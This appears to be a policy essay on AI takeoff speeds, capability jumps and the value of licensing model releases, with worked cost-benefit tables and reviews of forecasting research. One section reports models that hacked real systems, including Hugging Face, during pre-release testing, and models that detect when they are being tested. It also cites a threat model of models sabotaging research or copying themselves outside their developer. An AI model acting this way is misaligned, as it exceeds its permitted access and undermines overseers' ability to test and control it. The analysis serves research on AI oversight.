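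AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds arguments of this kind unconvincing, though not decisively so. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks.) Evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so the gap between chimpanzees and humans in those fields may reveal little about how hard it is to improve a mind that is being deliberately optimised for them. Much of human success may also come from language and from groups sharing what they learn. Self-improvement is a feedback loop, and feedback loops are common but rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else.

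The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects rapid progress without a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes his prediction that "merely very powerful" AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. The weaker kind might produce economic growth of 50% a year and the stronger kind 100%, with a gap of years between them. He has also defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Such a takeoff would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards, and Christiano has compared it to the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times.

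Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about what exists just before the most powerful system. If slightly weaker systems are already in wide use, people have seen most of the dangers in milder form, and other groups have nearly as much power as the owner of the newest system. Neither is true if the previous system was far weaker. AI Impacts considers slightly weaker predecessors more likely, because new products mostly replace ones that were nearly as good. For example, a new audio player can reach millions of computers in a day without much effect, because those computers already had one.

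However, world output is a poor warning signal for a licensing authority, because businesses take years to adopt a technology, but an attacker could use a dangerous ability on the day it became available. The authority could therefore face a sudden danger even if Christiano is right about the economy.

Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence suggests watching the speed of progress in physical technology once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists. Those who expect a fast takeoff think superhuman AI would follow within months and soon produce centuries' worth of inventions. Those who expect a slow takeoff think AI would also have to automate the factories and laboratories that build its hardware, so the same change would take years. Many sceptics expect science to speed up only modestly, with no takeoff.

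### AI that automates AI research

Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought have supplied a rule for when Yudkowsky's feedback loop grows and when it dies out, for the case of AI that improves AI software. Their model assumes a fixed supply of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But the easy discoveries come first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

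The outcome depends on a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. To double efficiency once more, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Since efficiency has just doubled, twice as many AI researchers are available, which halves the time they need. In the simplest version of the model:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

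If the first doubling takes six months, later ones go as follows.

| r | Months for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | Growth accelerates |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | Growth continues at a steady rate |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | Growth fades |

With r = 2, the doublings become so short that any number of them would fit into about 20 months, though physical limits would eventually stop the process. No model in the series is a jump, because each improves on the last by a predictable amount, and the models just arrive faster. But the later part of the series might look like one enormous leap to someone who sees only public releases.

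Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so that four times the labour produces only twice the progress. On that assumption, doubling the number of AI researchers with a fixed number of chips raises research output by only 41%, and growth accelerates only if r is above 2 rather than above 1. The argument therefore depends on how quickly good ideas run out and how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, both of which are hard to measure.

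### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Time horizons have grown steeply and mostly smoothly. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts the best models' horizon at about 30 seconds in 2022, four minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, six hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. In early 2025, Greenblatt thought much larger training runs might produce a leap to eight hours by that August, but they didn't. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, and he found no very large jumps.

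The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any one model's measured horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could more than double a single model's horizon or cut it by more than half. This matters for licensing because a jump is identified from a single model's horizon. The test has also become too easy. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few long tasks.

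METR updated its tests in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

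The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent more than eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing employees and studying internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from more than 40 tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

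Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. In August the company wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the figures there. The difference matters because a doubling of the pace is part of the threshold for extra caution in Anthropic's own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that they posed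 little catastrophic risk.

Even the shape of the curve is in dispute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that data from public models alone could support a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model with no other change of pace, but that adding the unreleased models rules this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew the same data and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if progress then continued at 1.63 times its earlier rate. It is therefore hard to tell a jump from hidden growth in unreleased models, even with some of their scores.

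If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra reasons that because some progress comes from extra training computation, software progress has to be two to three times as fast to double the total. Under her assumption about labour and experiments, this takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so she estimates that it takes around ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

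Other evidence suggests that AI is far from replacing researchers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. Given six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, the agents did all the engineering without human help but fell short on the research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models tried on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard expected of an employee. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2, METR itself thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research (METR, 2026).

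*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from Epoch's index with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies, at an 80% success rate. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is a serious objection to forecasts of when AI will automate whole jobs, but a weaker reason for regulators to relax. Hacking resembles METR's tasks more than it resembles office work, because an attacker can check at once whether a break-in has worked.

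Recent progress has been faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she thought this much too conservative. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz also relays the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and come close to full automation by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Both she and Todd are extrapolating from recent trends, and one year of faster growth at the end of a trend can be extrapolated in very different ways.

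If the pace at Anthropic stays at 1.9 times the old rate, the next twelve months will bring as much progress as 1.9 years at the old rate. If the pace rises by the same factor again, they will bring about 3.6 years' worth. The published data cannot yet distinguish between these cases, because the outcome depends on how fast ideas run out and how much the shortage of chips matters. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

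A smooth index also doesn't rule out a jump in one dangerous ability, because it averages dozens of tests, most of them unrelated to weapons or hacking. A new version of a model could help an amateur make a pathogen when the previous version could not, even if its overall score stayed exactly on trend.

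## How much a licence adds on each path

A licence to release AI models is useful only if it prevents harm that nobody would otherwise have prevented or repaired. The argument that it does so has four premises:

1. The dangerous model reaches the gate, the point at which the developer needs permission, before it does harm. The probability of this is e.
2. The official review detects the danger. The probability of this is d.
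3. Refusing permission prevents the harm.
4. Nobody would have repaired the harm after release anyway. The share that people would have repaired is s.

Developers would need the licence considered here before releasing a model to the public, as in most of the proposals. A sudden gain in capability strengthens some of the four premises and weakens the others.

### Harm before the gate

On a gradual path, the first premise is fairly safe. If Northfield's staff have worked with N-4 for six months without serious trouble, they have some reason to think they can handle N-5, which is only a little stronger. Most of the harm would come from outsiders such as fraudsters and hackers, who get access only at release. But if N-5 is far stronger than anyone expected, Northfield's own staff and computers are exposed first, along with any system the model can reach from there.

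METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes three dangers that tests just before release come too late to prevent. Someone could steal the weights, or employees could secretly misuse the model. The model itself could also, as early as training, pursue goals its developers never intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company.

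Such harm occurred in 2026. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were undergoing safety tests, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It paused part of its training for two weeks that summer to strengthen its safeguards.

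These incidents are good evidence against a high value of e for models that can hack on their own. They are weaker evidence about dangers that need a human user, because an amateur who wants help with a pathogen must first get access to the model. METR accepts that tests before release can prevent many such harms and considers them probably necessary, though insufficient. The value of e therefore depends on the type of danger as well as the speed of progress.

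### What the review adds

If progress is gradual, reviewers can rely on a model's record when they test its successor, but they can rely on it much less after a sudden jump in capability. Even gradual progress doesn't guarantee a good review. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Only dangers that the developer would have missed or ignored count towards the benefit of a licence. If Northfield's own tests would have led it to hold N-5 back, the official review has prevented nothing. But reviewers need not prove that a model is dangerous, because the developer has to wait while they are undecided. So d should include cases in which their doubts alone keep a dangerous model off the market.

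### What a refusal achieves

A refusal keeps N-5 off the market but doesn't stop another company from building something similar. A national licence also binds Northfield's domestic competitors, but not foreign ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the rival is less careful, a refusal that lasts longer than it takes the rival to catch up may prevent little harm. A sudden jump in capability may put the leader further ahead, in which case a refusal gives more time, unless the rival can steal or quickly rediscover the method.

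Extra time is valuable only if someone uses it to make the model safer. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the monthly chance of losing control of AI. If all of a company's computing power goes into safety research, that chance halves every 2.9 months and falls to about 6% of its original level after a year. If the research were half as productive, it would fall to about 24%. Gan fitted the 2.9 months to the AI Futures Project's judgements, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms.

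Delay can also add to the danger. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model of a given strength in the world, which grows every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on the size of the step. Slower progress prolongs the first danger without changing the second. By the time Northfield applies to release N-5, it has already taken the step by training the model, and METR points out that a trained model can still be stolen even if nobody uses it.

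The calculation below assumes that refusing a licence always works. It overstates the benefit of a licence to the extent that rivals or thieves get around a refusal.

### Repair after release

Harm from a slightly stronger model usually resembles harm from the one before. If N-5 writes somewhat better fraudulent emails than N-4, banks and email providers have already started to adapt, and Northfield can add safeguards or take the model offline. Taking it offline stops further misuse by outsiders if the model runs only on Northfield's computers, but it can't undo earlier harm, and it doesn't work if Northfield has published the weights. After a sudden jump in capability, the first incident may be catastrophic, and much of the damage may be beyond repair.

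OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a successful repair. During limited internal use, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This suggests that s is high when failures are small and users are few. But staff discovered the failures by using the model, which is awkward for supporters of licensing. If use reveals more problems than tests do, a rule that delays use also delays finding them.

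However, some harm may be irreparable even when progress is gradual. The first model that can help an amateur make a pathogen may appear when the trend predicts, and updating the software wouldn't contain a pathogen that had already been released.

### The benefit of one review

If refusal works, the expected benefit of licensing a release is

benefit = q · e · d · (1 − s) · H

where q is the chance that a model the developer wants to release is dangerous, and H is the harm it would do if nobody repaired any of it.

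These numbers are invented for illustration. Let q be 0.05 and H be 100, and let the licence cost 0.5 per release, including delay, paperwork and the mistaken refusal of harmless models. If one unit is a billion dollars, the harm is $100 billion and each licence costs $500 million.

| Path | e | d | s | Expected harm without a licence | Harm the licence prevents | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
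| Gradual gain | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| Jump visible at the gate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.6 | +1.1 |
| Jump inside the developer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

With gradual gains, the licence prevents 76% of the expected harm, but repair already keeps that harm so small that the licence costs more than it saves. If capability jumps while the model is still inside the developer, the expected harm is ten times as large and the licence prevents only 2% of it. The licence saves more than it costs only if the model's capability jumps and the model still reaches the licensing review before doing harm.

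With these numbers, the licence breaks even when its benefit of 5 · e · d · (1 − s) equals its cost of 0.5. The rule is therefore

e · d · (1 − s) > 0.1

The left-hand side is 0.076 for the gradual gain, 0.32 for the visible jump and 0.02 for the jump inside the developer.

Values halfway between neighbouring rows of the table show how the benefit of a licence changes as gains become more sudden. From the most gradual case to the most hidden, the benefit is 0.38, 1.28, 1.6, 0.71 and 0.1. It rises at first because the chance of repairing the harm falls faster than the chance of catching the model in review. After the middle case, most of the harm is already irreparable, so a more sudden jump mainly reduces the chance that anyone will catch the model in time.

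The loss on the gradual path depends heavily on assuming that people repair 90% of the harm. If they repair less than about 87%, the licence is worth having on that path too. If they repair only 20%, because a steady gain has produced a model that can help make a pathogen, the net benefit is 2.54, more than in any row of the table. A licence therefore works best when the ability is predictable and the harm is irreversible.

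The formula can give the wrong answer if people use averages for d and s. Suppose half of all dangerous models have obvious flaws, which reviewers always catch and developers could always fix after release. The other half have subtle flaws that reviewers always miss and nobody can fix. A licence then prevents no harm, because reviewers catch only the flaws that developers would have fixed anyway. But d and s both average 0.5, so the formula gives a reduction of a quarter in the harm from models that reach the gate. The right value of s is the share of harm that people would have repaired after release, counting only the dangers a review would catch.

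The formula also leaves out the benefit of any extra testing that licensing might prompt. Carpenter and Ezell argued that the threat of a veto makes drug companies test more than they otherwise would. If a licence had the same effect on AI developers, they would submit fewer dangerous models for approval, and some might discover a jump in capability earlier.

### Weighting the three paths

An authority has to decide on a licence before it knows which path it is on. If it gives the gradual path a probability of 60%, the visible jump 30% and the jump inside the developer 10%, the expected net benefit is

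0.6 × (−0.12) + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.1 × (−0.4) ≈ +0.22

If gradual gains have a probability of 90% and each of the two sorts of jump has a probability of 5%, the licence's expected value is about −0.07. If the two sorts of jump are equally likely, the expected value is zero when each has a probability of about 13%. Two people who agree on every other number can therefore disagree about licensing because one gives a visible jump a 5% chance and the other gives it 30%.

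The result also depends on how much harm a jump would do and how well reviewers can detect it. A jump could do more harm than a gradual gain because defenders have no time to prepare. The next table shows the results of tripling H for both sorts of jump, lowering d for the visible jump from 0.5 to 0.2, and making both changes together.

| Assumptions | 60/30/10 | 90/5/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | +0.22 | −0.07 |
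| H = 300 for jumps | +1.20 | +0.10 |
| d = 0.2 for the visible jump | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Both changes | +0.33 | −0.05 |

Under the 90/5/5 weights, the licence becomes worthwhile once the harm from a jump reaches about 186, less than twice the original figure. Under the 60/30/10 weights, it stops being worthwhile if reviewers would detect fewer than about 27% of the dangerous models that reach licensing review after a jump. Someone who thinks jumps are unlikely may therefore still favour a licence because the harm would be so large, while poor tests may lead someone who expects jumps to oppose one.

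A large enough H will justify almost any licence, even one that rarely detects anything, but it also makes alternatives more valuable, such as better security inside the companies. When a capability jump happens inside the developer, the licence leaves 4.9 of the 5 units of expected harm, so spending on protecting models before release could easily achieve more than spending on reviewing them at release.

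### Preparing for fast or slow progress

AI safety researchers have faced a similar choice about which scenarios to work on. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that researchers should mostly do technical work on fast takeoffs but try to bring about slow ones. In a slow takeoff, people would see the danger coming, and society might do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. One more piece of research would therefore matter more in a fast takeoff, where few others would have time to help. But people choosing a strategy shouldn't simply assume a fast takeoff, since their choices may affect how likely it is.

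The argument about neglected work supports licensing up to a point. When gains are gradual, developers, customers and courts can repair much of the damage, so a licence adds less. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord were discussing research that people can finish in advance. A licence has to work when a particular model arrives, and in the fastest scenarios the model may already be harmful before it comes up for review. A licence also applies to every release, so the authority can't use it only on the path where it helps most.

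In the comments under the essay, one reader thought fast takeoffs too unlikely to deserve most of the attention. The reply was that where to focus depends on both how likely each scenario is and how much difference the work would make in it. The weighted calculation above follows the same rule.

Regulation could also follow the advice to push towards slow progress by making sudden jumps rarer. In the example, moving ten percentage points of probability from the visible jump to the gradual path reduces expected harm without a licence by 0.35. It also lowers the net value of the licence by 0.12, because there is less harm for the licence to prevent. A rule that makes jumps rarer, like the standard against large jumps that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, can therefore reduce expected harm while weakening the case for reviewing each release.

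Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, put more emphasis on the slow case. He argued that if weaker systems show many of the same problems first, companies will work on them for commercial reasons, so people worried about catastrophe should look ahead for the parts that companies will neglect. A licensing authority could apply this in its reviews by spending less time on routine errors that annoy paying customers and concentrating on dangers that companies have little reason to fix or can't fix after release, such as help with biological weapons.

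*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that wider use of AI before it becomes much more powerful could improve government decisions and perhaps strengthen defences against biological weapons. Wider use could also help more people make such weapons, but the post favours it on balance. If that is right, delaying harmless models loses safety benefits as well as commercial ones, and the 0.5 in the example should include both losses.

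### Economic models of caution

The calculation so far treats each release separately. Economists have studied how fast to adopt a risky technology when people learn about its dangers along the way. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how that learning happens.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage grows with its capability, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. People learn only by waiting, so each quiet year makes them more confident that no disaster is coming. A sector should switch when

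present gain > μ · λ · η · lasting loss

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which disaster occurs if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The lasting loss includes the damage and the output the old technology would have produced.

The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, so 20 years without a disaster lower μ to about 8%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

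Adoption should therefore be slower when the technology improves faster, because a disaster would do more damage. This holds when the damage would outweigh the technology's benefits; when the damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt faster. The result matters for licensing because the technology in this model improves smoothly, so steep growth can be a reason for caution even if no AI model ever departs from the trend. The gradual row of the invented example leaves out this effect because it keeps H at 100.

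In Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. The government in the model can improve the outcome by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date. That would be closer to licensing uses of AI than to licensing AI models, since a general-purpose model reaches hospitals, banks and hackers on the day of its release.

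The assumption that people learn only by waiting is doubtful for AI. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by the economist Joshua Gans, assumes instead that people learn about harms by using the technology. Faster adoption then generally reveals problems sooner, which allows an earlier response. Economic Policy's summary of this work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives the example of whether AI will replace workers, which is hard to find out without real use. The argument is strongest when people can reverse adoption. In another paper, Gans finds that measures taken after harm, especially liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios.

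OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports Gans's argument for learning by use, for failures that the company could contain and fix. For a danger such as a pathogen, learning by use would mean learning from a catastrophe, so waiting is safer if tests or research can reveal more about the danger in the meantime.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models learning both before and after release. A product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The company first pays for tests, whose results are public. If the product goes on sale, its use provides more information. Under the best policy, the company abandons the product if the probability that it is good falls below a low threshold, and releases it once that probability reaches a high threshold. After release, the company withdraws the product if the probability falls to a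 third threshold between the two.

In this model, a company facing no liability or regulation would release the product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad. Henry and colleagues compare liability, withdrawal orders and a system in which a regulator controls both approval and withdrawal. If a good product brings no benefits beyond the company's profit, full liability is enough. If it brings small benefits to others, the best policy combines liability with approval and withdrawal. If those benefits are large, the regulator should drop liability and make the standards for approval and withdrawal more lenient, because otherwise the company would do too little testing and abandon promising products too early.

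This is an argument against very strict licensing of a technology as useful as AI, but it depends on withdrawal ending the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing N-4 brings benefits of 10 if it is good, and a loss of 6 if it is bad and Northfield can withdraw it after a few months. Release is then worthwhile if N-4 is at least 37.5% likely to be good. If the harm is permanent and the loss is 100, the probability has to be at least about 91%. Henry and colleagues' model also places no limit on how much a company can pay in damages, which is unrealistic for the catastrophes Shavell singled out.

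Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose harm becomes clearer only after they begin, when stopping them is still possible but expensive. Their main example is a merger. They work out when a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision. A similar question would arise for an AI licence if other businesses built their products on N-4 and a later withdrawal would disrupt them all.

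*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by use with learning by waiting. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale it back down. The regulator doesn't know exactly how the company learns or how far its interests differ from society's. The best protection against the worst case is a cap on the level of the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. A licence could work this way if it let Northfield offer N-5 to a few thousand users first and to more users later. But in the paper's model, the company chooses how far to scale up. If a training run produces a much stronger AI model than anyone planned, the company may have exceeded the cap before anyone knows it.

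Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, conclude that economic theory supports liability more than advance restrictions when a technology's future is this uncertain. They would restrict developers in advance only for "specific, foreseeable, and preventable harms", and cite nuclear power as a warning. In 1962 the American regulator began accepting applications only for proven reactor types. Light-water reactors came to dominate the industry, though experts at the time didn't consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety.

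Although jumps are by definition hard to foresee, their test doesn't necessarily rule out licensing against them, because reviewers can foresee a danger without knowing when it will arrive. For example, nobody can say which model will first enable an amateur to make a pathogen, but reviewers can test every new model for that ability. They can't test for an ability that nobody has thought of, and the case for a licence is much weaker there, even though the harm could be just as large.

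## Whether a regulator can detect a capability jump in advance

A regulator could learn of a dangerous new ability from forecasters who predict it before training begins, testers who notice it during training, or reviewers who find it in the finished model. A licence for release requires only that reviewers can find it, because N-5 already exists when Northfield applies. If the licence were for training, the regulator would have to depend on prediction, because there would be nothing to test yet.

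### Why training loss is predictable and abilities often are not

A language model learns by guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how wrong the guesses are on average. As developers use more computation, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of it:

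L = c / C^γ + h

C is the training computation, h is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and c and γ are constants that a developer can estimate from small training runs. If γ were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the loss above h by 11%. Northfield could therefore predict N-5's loss fairly well before paying for the full training run.

The predicted loss is a poor guide to any particular skill, because the loss averages over everything in the text. Suppose one token in a million depends on knowing how to exploit a flaw in a web browser, and learning this lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss then falls by 0.000004, too little to notice.

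Attempts to predict test scores from loss have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that a simple linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, or fall and then recover, according to the research review in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026).

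### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, on which models do no better than chance up to a certain size and then suddenly improve. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the improvement looked sudden because researchers had mostly used all-or-nothing scores, which hide progress until a model gets everything right.

Suppose a test has 50 arithmetic questions, each with an eight-digit answer, and marks an answer correct only if all eight digits are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁸.

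| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right | Expected score out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.007% | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0.4% | 0 |
| C | 70% | 5.8% | 3 |
| D | 90% | 43% | 22 |

The share of digits answered correctly rises by 20 percentage points from each model to the next. An examiner who counts correct digits could predict from the first three models that D will get 90% of digits right, and then calculate that it will get 43% of whole answers right. If the examiner counted only whole answers, the earlier scores would be 0, 0 and 3, and D's result would probably come as a surprise.

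Better scoring removes some apparent jumps, but not all. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually, and still found emergence on two standard tests. They also point out that what matters in practice may itself be all-or-nothing, as in the earlier example of the 100-step attack.

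The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, encountered a real example of a capability jump in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Mythos was moderately better than its predecessor in average steps completed, but it was the first model to finish the attack.

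Chance may also affect which abilities a model gains. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites evidence that on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail entirely depending on the random numbers training starts with. Larger models are more likely to succeed. In the paper's own experiments, on models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten random starts for each size, abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier words to attend to. Those models are tiny by today's standards, but if frontier models behave the same way, even an excellent forecaster could give Northfield only a probability that N-5 will have a particular ability.

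### What forecasters can predict before training

Ruan and colleagues found a way to forecast abilities without training any models. They collected the test scores of 77 models from 21 families and found that a single general factor explained nearly 80% of the differences between them, and three factors about 97%. Their method links these factors to the score on a harder task:

log(score ÷ (1 − score)) = β · S + α

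S = θ · log C + ν

S stands for the model's general abilities, β and α describe the task, and θ and ν describe how efficiently a family of models turns computation into ability. Ruan and colleagues fitted the formulas to weaker models and used them to predict how stronger ones would perform. The method worked on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. It also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions on its own, from the scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5. After publishing their forecasts in May 2024, Ruan and colleagues checked them against 20 newly released models, again with good results.

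The second formula is the difficult one for a licensing authority, because no one can measure N-5's general abilities until N-5 exists. Before then, forecasters have to estimate them from the planned computation and assume that N-5 will be about as efficient as Northfield's earlier models. If Northfield has found a much better training method, θ and ν will change and the forecast will be too low, which is the case that worries the regulator.

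Snell and colleagues tackled a harder problem, in which every existing model still performs at chance level. They used fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of one task, and found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They described this with a curve:

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + b

The researchers fine-tuned models on different numbers of examples and measured the loss at which the ability first appeared for each number. They then extended this curve down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, which gave the loss at which a model with no fine-tuning should acquire the ability. The curve relating loss to training computation shows roughly how much computation that takes. On four standard tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value, and in some cases the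 method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation as those used to make the prediction.

A reviewer could use this method on N-4 to learn about N-5, for example by fine-tuning N-4 on virology problems. The reviewer would need a good set of such problems and would be deliberately making the model more dangerous. If N-5 uses ten times as much computation as N-4, it is outside the range in which Snell and colleagues showed the method works.

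In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how long such forecasts stay valid. They used about 7,000 models to estimate the best score developers can realistically reach with a given amount of computation, defined as the score that only 2% of models exceed. They estimated this ceiling from one period's models and compared it with the next period's. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, because developers were getting more out of the same computation.

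This is encouraging for a regulator who wants to know what an ordinary model of a given size can do. It is weaker evidence about the frontier, because Zhang and colleagues compared only models within the range of computation that earlier models had covered.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release dates to predict how highly users would rate the best models, then used those ratings to predict test scores. The method's typical error on past models was about ten percentage points. In February 2025 they forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, and 66% of those in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They expected agents to reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified around March 2026 and on Cybench around December 2026.

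### Noticing an ability during training

A regulator that oversees training can wait for more evidence before it decides. The most precise warnings so far come from very small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language to predict when each would learn to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The models differed only in their random starting points. A simpler mechanism, which attends to the previous token, always formed first. Its appearance gave a median warning of 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run, compared with 50 steps for a warning rule based on the loss.

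Howe then tried the rule on new models without changing it. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in ten out of ten models with a different design, and in nine out of ten trained on a different language. But in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the rule wrongly predicted the ability in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning it. Adding a second signal removed these false alarms.

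Researchers can give this kind of warning only if they know which mechanism comes before the ability. They know it for pattern copying, but nobody has identified such a mechanism for breaking into a browser or designing a pathogen.

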